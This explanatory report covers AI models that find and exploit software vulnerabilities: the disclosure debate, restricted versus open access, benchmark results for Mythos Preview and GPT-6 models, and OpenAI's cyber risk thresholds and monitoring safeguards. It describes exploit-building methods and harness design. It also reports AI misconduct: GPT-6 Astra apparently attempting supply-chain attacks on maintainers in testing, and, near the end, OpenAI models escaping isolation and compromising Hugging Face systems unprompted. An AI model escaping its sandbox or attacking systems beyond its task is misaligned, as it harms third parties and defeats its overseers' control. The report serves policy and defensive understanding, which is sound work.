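# AI that finds software vulnerabilities: catastrophic risk or tool to be widely shared?

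## Software vulnerabilities and the dispute over who may use AI to find them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. Criminals and governments use such flaws to steal data, extort money and spy, and until recently few people had the skill to find new ones. AI models can now do much of this work. The same ability lets software maintainers find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly because of this ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was limiting the model to a small group of large technology firms, hoping to give defenders time to strengthen their systems. Security engineers and policy researchers have argued since then over whether such a restriction protects the public or mostly weakens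 the defenders who were left out.

### The life of a flaw

Suppose a program on an office server prompts each visitor for a name and reserves memory for 64 characters. The programmer assumed that no name would be longer, so the program doesn't check the length. If a visitor sends 500 characters, the program copies them all, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including a record of which instruction to run next. Usually the program just crashes. But someone who works out what is stored next to those 64 characters can choose the excess so that the program runs their commands. The missing length check is the vulnerability, and the message built to take advantage of it is the exploit. The fix may be a single line that rejects long names. Both the attacker and the person fixing the program need to know where the check is missing.

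A flaw is called a zero-day while it has no fix, whether the maker doesn't know about it or hasn't yet repaired it, because defenders have had zero days to install a repair. A criminal who finds it first can use it against every server that runs the program. Honest researchers normally follow coordinated disclosure, also known as responsible disclosure. According to Linux Today's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure*, the researcher tells the maker privately, the maker deals with the flaw, and the full details are made public then or later. Researchers commonly set a deadline, often 90 days, so that the maker cannot delay indefinitely.

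A flaw remains dangerous after it is published. It is then an N-day, meaning that it is publicly known and can be repaired, but every organisation that runs the program still has to install the fix. This delay is called the patch gap, and it can be long for good reason. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that a hasty fix can break working systems, as a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike did at airports around the world in 2024. Software makers therefore test fixes before releasing them, and administrators test them again before installing them, while trying to keep their services running. During this time, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) mentions a test in which Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in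 the kernel, or core, of Windows. A hospital that installs updates once a month can remain exposed for weeks after such an exploit is written.

The people who fix, find and exploit flaws want different things. Software makers control the fix, but their customers suffer most of the damage from a flaw. Much of the code in commercial products comes from unpaid volunteers, who maintain it without security staff. Independent researchers look for flaws out of curiosity, for reputation, or for bug bounties, the rewards that makers pay for private reports. Criminals mostly want cheap methods that work, such as exploiting a published flaw in a machine that has not been repaired. States can be patient and keep a zero-day secret for their own use, but they do not always need an exotic one. Ee and Kraprayoon recount that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group the US government attributes to China, got into important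 networks through flaws in ordinary network appliances.

### The older quarrel over disclosure and tools

Coordinated disclosure grew out of a compromise in an earlier dispute. In *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that researchers used to report flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. When researchers announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details, companies dismissed it as theoretical. Companies repaired the flaws only under full disclosure, in which researchers published all the details to everyone at once. Opponents feared that this helped unskilled attackers. Computerworld's *Debate erupts over disclosure of software security holes* reported that Marcus Ranum, who had founded a company that made intrusion-detection software, said at the Black Hat security conference in 2000 that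 full disclosure was creating "armies of script kiddies", people who run attacks they could not have written. Even a Computerwoche columnist who had favoured disclosure later conceded that thieves had stolen most of the money through flaws already disclosed. The compromise gave software makers time to repair flaws before publication, while the threat of publication kept pressure on them. Schneier thinks the arrangement works only while that threat is real.

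Tools for finding vulnerabilities provoked the same dispute. In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network and listed its security flaws. One critic, the security expert Donn Parker, predicted an internet "completely wrecked in a sea of information anarchy", and Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, parted ways with him over the planned release. Bahue (1995), in *Summary: Satan-where to find it*, relayed a staged schedule: selected expert sites received the program on 24 February, selected major sites on 15 March and the public on 5 April. The expert sites therefore had it almost six weeks before the public. People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks, according to Pessimists Archive's *Before MYTHOS, SATAN*, but Parker's prediction did not come true. "Fortunately, the Internet survived," Farmer told Farrow (2014), in *Interview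 with Dan Farmer*. The release also failed to bring the widespread repairs that had been hoped for. The next year Farmer used SATAN to audit thousands of websites and found flaws that their owners had left unpatched.

Metasploit, which appeared in 2003, went further by supplying working exploits and not just a list of weaknesses. Critics again expected it to let unskilled people carry out attacks. It became standard equipment for penetration testers, whom organisations hire to break into their own systems, and criminals use it too. Advocates of wide access to AI rely heavily on this record, which does count against forecasts of rapid disaster. It is weaker evidence that the releases made anyone safer, since the internet survived SATAN but might have had fewer break-ins without it. The tools were also narrower than an AI agent, which can look for unpublished flaws and choose its own next step.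 SATAN looked only for flaws that had already been published, as Brown (1995) noted in *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* on the eve of its release, and it explained how to fix them. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) similarly note in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that Metasploit gave more people access to exploits, but only to a curated set, and that a human operator still picked the target.

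### From closed to open

Developers can release an AI model in more ways than SATAN, which was either on the internet or not. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges these options on a scale. At one end, a developer keeps a model entirely to itself. The next option is a closed model that outsiders use through the developer's own service. Because their requests pass through the developer's computers, the developer can refuse some of them, watch for misuse and cut off an account.

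Under vetted access, a variant of the closed model, developers give the strongest abilities only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI first released GPT‑6 Cyber, which finds flaws and develops fixes, to a small number of approved customers. Developers check users because requests alone reveal little about their purpose. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, observes that legitimate security work and criminal hacking look identical unless one knows what the user intends.

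Open-weight models are the most widely accessible, because anyone can download, run and modify their parameters (the numbers set during training). A hospital can use one without sending its data to another company, and researchers can study its internal workings. Users can also remove its safeguards, and the developer can't see what they do with it. Bengio and colleagues stress that releasing a model this way is irreversible. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop casual users, but determined users will find another copy.

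### Three positions

Those who would restrict the strongest models start from the fact that a developer can widen access later but can never withdraw a dangerous model's weights once they are published. CNAS's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) adds the familiar point that defenders must secure everything, while attackers need to succeed only once. Skill used to limit how many people could exploit that advantage. Happe and colleagues argue that AI agents have sharply lowered the skill required, at very little cost per attack, and that the net effect in the short term favours attackers. They take from the older ethics of hacking tools the rule that a tool should be withheld if it lowers the barrier to misuse significantly more than it helps defence. On this view even a temporary delay is worthwhile, because it gives defenders time to repair flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit.

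The case against restricting access is that attackers have always had enough flaws to exploit, while defenders lack the staff to fix them. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, writes from long experience that hired testers nearly always get in, and that organisations have a backlog of known weaknesses they have no time to fix. AI could give them perhaps a hundred agents for every human engineer, but somebody has to turn raw models into reliable defensive tools. Saxe expects that work to come from security teams in thousands of companies, open-source enthusiasts and graduate students, most of whom will not be on a developer's list of approved users. Fixing flaws also gives lasting protection. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, gives the example of 271 flaws that Mozilla found in its Firefox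 browser with Mythos and fixed, which attackers can no longer use against an updated copy. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that safeguards may slow misuse for a while, but that attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines can remove them.

Ee and Kraprayoon hold the main middle position. They coined the term "differential access" for shaping who gets AI's cyber abilities so that defenders have the largest possible advantage over attackers. One half of this is restricting access, which creates an adaptation buffer, the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its general availability. The other half is helping defenders by choosing which of them matter most, building tools that a water utility can run, and sending engineers to install them. They argue that without this help the buffer only postpones the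 trouble, and compare it to China's zero-Covid policy, which held the virus off for two years while too few elderly people were vaccinated. Schneier and David Lie also accept a limited release, but argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that it is too narrow. They say that some fifty large organisations cannot replace specialists in medical devices or industrial controls, and that a private company should not decide alone whose systems get defended first.

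### What they disagree about

Nearly everyone in this dispute wants to protect organisations such as hospitals without helping criminals, and they disagree mostly about facts. Chris Wysopal, co-founder of the security firm Veracode, asks in *‘Dangerous’ AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* (2026) whether a particular restriction meaningfully reduces the risk or mainly slows defenders down. The answer depends on several separate judgements, and a person can agree with supporters of restriction on some and with opponents on others.

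One part of the dispute is how much harm these tools could do. If attackers can already break in whenever they like, finding more zero-days adds little. As evidence, Saxe notes that AI had not produced a surge in successful attacks by June 2026. This is a sensible test, but its result could change. Saxe accepts this and promises to say so if the evidence ever supports locking a model down. A month later, Happe and colleagues described the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. A single case is not a surge, but it makes Saxe's evidence harder to rely on.

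Restricting access certainly delays law-abiding users, but an intelligence service may build its own model or steal one, and a petty criminal may simply wait for a cheap one. In July, researchers told Axios for its *Future of Cybersecurity* newsletter (2026) that restricted access, high costs and a lack of incentive to change tactics had kept cybercriminals from adopting AI, and that these barriers were starting to fall. Both camps can cite this as evidence, since restriction did hold some people back, but only for a short time.

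The likely length of the delay is easier to estimate. Ee and Kraprayoon cite past trends in which open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about eight months, and Bengio and colleagues put the gap at under a year. Restriction could fail sooner through theft or a leak. Just Security reports that at least one group had already gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors.

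Eight months is plenty of time for a browser maker with a large security team, but it may be of no use to a port authority that runs old software and has nobody to update it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that such organisations have relied on the assumption that attackers would not bother with them, and that with AI, attacking them takes little effort. A short delay in which defenders install fixes is therefore worth more than a long one in which fixes are written but not installed.

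## What AI models can do with software flaws

The value of a delay also depends on what people could do with access to the strongest models. AI models have become better at finding flaws, repairing them and writing exploits, but at different rates. Researchers have measured exploit-writing far more closely than the other two.

### How a model searches a program

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the model to look for vulnerabilities. The researchers placed a program and its source code in a container, a closed environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code and guessed where it might fail. It then ran the program to test each guess, adding checks where it needed more information, and dropped those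 that proved wrong. It reported either that it had found no flaw or that it had found one, with an input that triggered it and steps for reproducing it. With the office program that stores visitors' names, a model would find that nothing limits a name's length, try one of 500 characters and watch for a crash.

The crash matters because language models can describe flaws that do not exist. AddressSanitizer, a tool that monitors a running program, raises an alarm whenever the program accesses memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because this tool reliably separates real ones from imagined ones. They sent Mozilla 112 Firefox reports from an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine. Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm. If a hospital's website shows one patient's record to another, nothing crashes, so confirming the flaw requires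 knowing who was allowed to see the record.

The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. Anthropic's harness was simple. The researchers first had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and a file that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. They then started many copies of the model, beginning with the highest-rated files, and gave each copy a different file so that they would not all report the same flaw. A final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

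In *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026), OpenAI describes a longer pipeline that it built to search the Linux kernel. "Scout" and "analyst" agents look for flaws, and later stages confirm each one, assess whether an attacker could exploit it, and write a patch. Mozilla connected its harness to its existing systems for testing, removing duplicate reports and releasing updates. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) that the capability of the entire pipeline matters, not the model's judgement alone. This complicates every comparison between models, because two teams can get quite different results from the same model.

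Finding, fixing and exploiting a flaw all require understanding how the program goes wrong. Defenders often want a basic exploit too, to prove to a busy maintainer that a flaw is worth fixing. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) says that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. Carlini and colleagues report that the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to write exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, rather than from specific training, and that the same improvements made it better at writing patches. A developer would therefore struggle to train a model that is expert at repairing code but doesn't know how to attack it.

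Still, Anthropic found in its earlier work with Mozilla that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding Firefox flaws than at exploiting them, and that finding one cost about a tenth as much as writing an exploit. For a short time, until Mythos Preview, defenders therefore had a model that helped them more than it helped attackers.

### What Mythos Preview found

Carlini and colleagues tested the model mainly on flaws that nobody had reported, for which it could not simply reproduce a published answer from its training data.

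One of the new flaws was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. It let anyone who could connect to a machine over the network crash that machine repeatedly. The flaw combined two small mistakes, the first usually harmless and the second normally impossible to reach. Anthropic ran its harness on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the total is a fairer measure of what it cost to find the flaw.

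Another flaw had gone unnoticed for 16 years in FFmpeg, a library that many video services use. The program used a certain number to mean "nothing here yet", but a deliberately malformed video could contain a real piece of picture with that same number. Testers had fed FFmpeg millions of random videos over the years, a technique called fuzzing, without triggering the problem. A random file is very unlikely to meet such a condition, but a reader who understands the code can work it out. Although the flaw went unnoticed for so long, Carlini and colleagues do not consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

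The model was good at exploiting new flaws but did not always succeed. It found a flaw in software that keeps customers' programs apart on shared cloud computers, but could not build a working exploit for it. It did write an exploit for a file server in the FreeBSD operating system that gave an outsider without a password complete control. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening to find a flaw this severe and had a working exploit the next morning. This result bears most directly on the argument that AI lowers the skill needed to exploit flaws, since the engineers contributed little beyond the request.

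Anthropic also repeated an experiment on Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 had found flaws there, which Mozilla had since fixed. Given several hundred attempts to turn them into exploits, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and came close another 29 times. These figures count attempts, not different flaws, and the exploits are not complete attacks on a browser. Anthropic had cautioned that Opus 4.6's exploits worked only in a test environment without some of Firefox's protections, most importantly the sandbox, a barrier that confines the damage when one component fails. In a separate case, though, Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser and got past such barriers.

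Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model had identified thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. By April 2026 maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could not describe the rest without exposing users. It instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some reports. When Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can use its fingerprint to check that it existed in April. Mozilla's count is easier to interpret because it comes from the organisation that had to fix the bugs. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 Firefox bugs found with Mythos as high severity.

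### Practice targets and a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview independently in April. Some of its tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a particular skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion requires many steps across several machines.

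AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so the result is little evidence of whether it can attack industrial equipment.

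These networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no defensive software and no security staff responding to the attack, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It also started with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not tell from the test whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

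A month later, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported higher scores for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of the model from the stronger one that Anthropic's partners received in April, and attributes the Cooling Tower success to the stronger one. The figure of 3 in 10 therefore understates what those partners had. It also depends on the limit AISI set for each attempt, 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. The news site The Decoder reports that AISI is now building simulations with active defences.

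### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Older tests often counted a crash as success, although crashing a program is usually much easier than controlling it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides the work of building an exploit into 16 achievements on five levels. At the lowest level, the model gets the program to execute the faulty code. At the second, it makes the flaw produce a visible failure, such as a crash. At the third, it gains controlled access to memory inside the sandbox, and at the fourth it reaches memory outside the sandbox. At the highest level, it takes over the program and can run any code.

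The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and many other programs, with V8's normal defences switched on. The model receives the source code, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It gets 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool use. A computer program grades the results. To test whether a model can read protected memory, for example, the grader puts a random number there and checks whether the exploit returns it, so a model cannot pass by merely claiming success.

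In May 2026 all eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes, but almost none got further than the sandbox. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained full control through one flaw, and only when it ran in OpenAI's own harness. Mythos Preview gained full control through 18 of the 41 flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) counted 21 after adding runs in which the harness automatically prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. On the 16-point scale, The Decoder gave average scores of 9.90 for Mythos Preview and 5.51 for GPT-5.5.

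Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, cites somewhat different results on the same test from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation: 57.2% for Mythos Preview, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The order is the same, but the gap between the first two is narrower than in The Decoder's figures, which correspond to about 62% and 34%. Differences in how the tests were run may explain part of this. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) examines one such condition on ExploitBench by comparing agents that decide when to stop with agents that must continue from a summary of their work so far.

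ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find flaws, and an attack on V8 is only part of an attack on a browser. Market prices give a rough idea of how much is missing. Google pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these known flaws, while Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered up to $3 million for a new, complete method of breaking into Chrome. Because the flaws are public, a model might also have read about how to exploit them, but memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation. For one flaw, Mythos Preview built a more reliable exploit than any published one, using a plan that Lee and another expert had privately discussed and dismissed as too complex.

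By September, ExploitBench was too easy to show which of two leading models is better. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. The gap between restricted and public models that Lee and Brumley measured in May therefore shows only how the models compared that month.

*ExploitGym* (2026) uses a broader set of 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and the rest in the Linux kernel. Cheng and colleagues give the model the code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The model must then run unauthorised code on the target and retrieve a secret. In the standard setting, it has two hours and the target's main defences are switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded using the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. Mythos Preview retrieved the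 secret in another 69 cases by exploiting a different flaw, which would be just as useful to a real attacker.

The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws can lead to full control in the standard setting, so even a perfect model would not score 100%. Mythos Preview exploited 17% of all the flaws. If the true figure is 65%, it exploited about 27% of the flaws that can lead to full control.

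Unlike those two tests, SCONE-bench requires a model to find the flaw first, but it covers only smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. Cheng and colleagues used 12 contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended, and gave each model eight tries per contract in a simulation. Mythos Preview broke all 12 and took a simulated $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model.

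### From exercises to a thousand Linux exploits

OpenAI's published results show the same rise over a longer period. On its capture-the-flag exercises, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI usually gives a model 12 tries at these exercises and counts one success as a pass, whereas AISI averages over single attempts. OpenAI's method fits an attacker who can fail eleven times without consequences, but it would overstate the chances of an attacker who would be exposed by the first failure.

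A year later OpenAI was testing its models on software in everyday use. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. *GPT‑6 Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI trained the model to stay within limits that the researcher sets. OpenAI rates the model's cyber abilities as "Critical" on its own risk scale. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, built 166 with the same harness, so most of the nearly sixfold increase must come from the change of model.

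All 948 were local privilege escalations, which let someone who already has an ordinary account on a machine become its administrator. An intruder needs another way in before using one. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, noted that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. But Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) mentions at least ten previously unknown techniques. OpenAI put the cost of the run at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 for each flaw, including a proposed patch. A large company, a government or a successful criminal group could easily afford that.

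About half a year after Mozilla fixed the 271 Firefox bugs found with Mythos, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. It also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. One thorough search had not been enough to clear Firefox of serious flaws, either because it missed many or because new code introduced more.

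InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports two further tests. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded in 40.3% of attacks on web applications whose source code it could not see, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra. It also completed 95% of a set of tasks based on flaws in three widely used server programs, while a version of Astra for vetted users refused every task. Astra scored zero because of its safeguards, so the result does not measure its skill. A public model with a low score may likewise have an ability that a user could reach by getting around its refusals.

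GPT-6 Cyber also scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. But in June, the security news site CyberMaterial had reported a score of 39.5% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. Either GPT-5.6 Cyber was worse at this task than its predecessor or OpenAI had changed how it ran the test.

### Sceptical findings and replies

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, some people replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of tests and had been released without disaster. Epoch AI attributes the similar scores partly to some early comparisons using the weaker of two versions of Mythos Preview. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the leading models. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into an index, on which the version of Mythos Preview given to partners was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was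 two or three months ahead. These tests mostly measure exploit-writing, and Epoch AI considers the jump in that skill clear.

A startup called AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had discovered. If this is right, restricting the strongest model does little to stop others from finding such flaws. But recognising a flaw is easier than discovering it. Someone who picks out the thirty lines that contain the mistake and asks a model what is wrong with them has already done most of the search. Mythos Preview started with the whole of OpenBSD and wasn't told that there was a flaw to find.

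A fair reply to this objection is that Anthropic's harness also divided the search into small pieces, by assigning each copy of the model a file. A defender could do the same with a small model, running it on every file or even every function, and Epoch AI notes that many people can search in parallel this way. The small model would then be run on thousands of harmless pieces of code for each faulty one. A fair test would have to include both kinds and count false alarms as well as hits, because a model that flags everything as dangerous will catch every real flaw.

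Extra spending is another possible explanation for the discoveries. Across 21 notable organisations, Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities recorded in May 2026 was 262% above the 2025 average. Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million in usage credits to its partners, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of these flaws. In an Anthropic experiment that partly addresses this question, Carlini and colleagues ran several models once on each of about 7,000 starting points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, while Mythos Preview produced 595 and took complete control of ten programs. The models had equal numbers of attempts, but a run with a stronger model may cost more, so its advantage for the same amount of money could be smaller.

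Mythos Preview's most discouraging result came from curl, a widely used program for transferring data and one of the most heavily checked. Curl's maintainers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems better than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI infers that earlier AI models were already very good at finding flaws. That seems right for a project whose maintainers had used those models thoroughly, but it may not hold for the far larger amount of software that nobody has checked with any AI tool. An older, cheaper model might find plenty of flaws there too.

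Although four out of five reports were false alarms, the curl maintainers remarked on how few there were, and the security company Cloudflare had a similar impression. Curl has so few flaws left to find that even a careful searcher will be wrong much of the time. Anthropic hired security professionals to review a larger sample of 198 of the model's reports. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. These reports had already passed the harness's checks, and most concerned memory errors, which are the easiest kind to confirm. The rate for other flaws could well be worse.

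False reports matter because people have to read them. Pesoli and colleagues express the cost of each confirmed flaw as

(G + V) / (N × p)

where G is the cost of generating the reports, V the cost of checking them, N the number of reports and p the share that are real. Suppose that a small model is free to run and produces 1,000 reports, of which 2% are real, and that each takes an hour to check. The maintainers spend 1,000 hours to obtain 20 flaws, or 50 hours for each. If a stronger model finds the same 20 in only 25 reports, they spend an hour and a quarter on each flaw. Both models have found the same flaws, but a volunteer who maintains a program in the evenings can use only the second list.

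## How the capability came to be classed as high-risk

AI developers had named this level of skill before any model reached it. A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop work. The developer tests each new model and, if it has crossed the threshold, must provide the protections promised for that level, such as tighter security around the model's parameters, training to refuse attackers' requests, or monitoring of users. Writing the rule early helps because there is not yet a finished product that the rule would keep off the market. But the companies write these rules themselves, grade their own models, and can change the rules later.

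### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep cyber operations small, for example by running whole operations itself against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A model is Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal.

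A model that broke into thousands of ordinary company networks by familiar methods would be classed as High, while one that independently found new ways into browsers, phones and power-station controls would be classed as Critical.

If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI must protect its parameters from theft. It must also have safeguards against misuse before giving outsiders access, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before using it widely inside the company. If a model reaches the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Those safeguards and controls apply during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model. An internal committee recommends whether the safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

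The High standard requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls this standard "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would suffice. OpenAI had not written a standard for Critical when it published the framework in April 2025.

OpenAI also tries to rate a model at its most dangerous, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available harness. The rating therefore reflects capabilities that may go far beyond what an ordinary user can get out of the model.

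### From High to Critical in seven months

In December 2025 OpenAI announced that it would plan and test as though each new model could reach the High level. Its plain-language description of that level differed slightly from the framework's, because a model could qualify by "meaningfully" assisting with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants, even if it did not automate them.

The first High rating came two months later, for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model OpenAI built for programming. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* dates the announcement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to 5 February 2026. According to AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, OpenAI extended the same approach in March to GPT-5.4 Thinking, its first general-purpose model with safeguards for that level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*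 (2026) shows that by July the company was treating every model in its new family as High, including the cheapest.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Cyber rating | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex | High | Public |
| March | GPT-5.4 Thinking | High | Public |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | Public |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | Vetted users |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Public, with safeguards |
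| November | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Vetted users |

The July and August entries show that models with the same rating can give users very different access. GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol were both rated High, but Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that in testing, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work and GPT-5.6 Sol to 1.5%.

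GPT-6 Astra, not the specialised GPT-6 Cyber, was the first model OpenAI rated Critical. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the Critical level. By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to make the designation, according to its *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company's security experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to break in. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the search. After 29 hours, Astra had combined new flaws into a working exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official version, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its exploit. In a test on a hardened operating-system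 kernel, Astra found new flaws and built an exploit within 12 hours, though an attacker would already need some access to the machine to use it.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

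The evidence that Astra meets the definition is strong but incomplete, because the definition requires success in "many" hardened critical systems. The browser and the kernel were two targets in a laboratory, and Irregular's result suggests that the best-defended systems were still out of reach. OpenAI seems to have applied its own definition cautiously, which is reasonable for a safety rule, but a "Critical" classification therefore does not imply that Astra could break into any system.

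### What the Critical rating changed

In August OpenAI encrypted Astra's parameters, confined the model to isolated test environments and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Automated monitors began reading Astra's written reasoning and its actions whenever it used tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

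The company also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold. The company did this partly because of Astra and partly because other OpenAI models had broken out of their isolation during an internal security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face.

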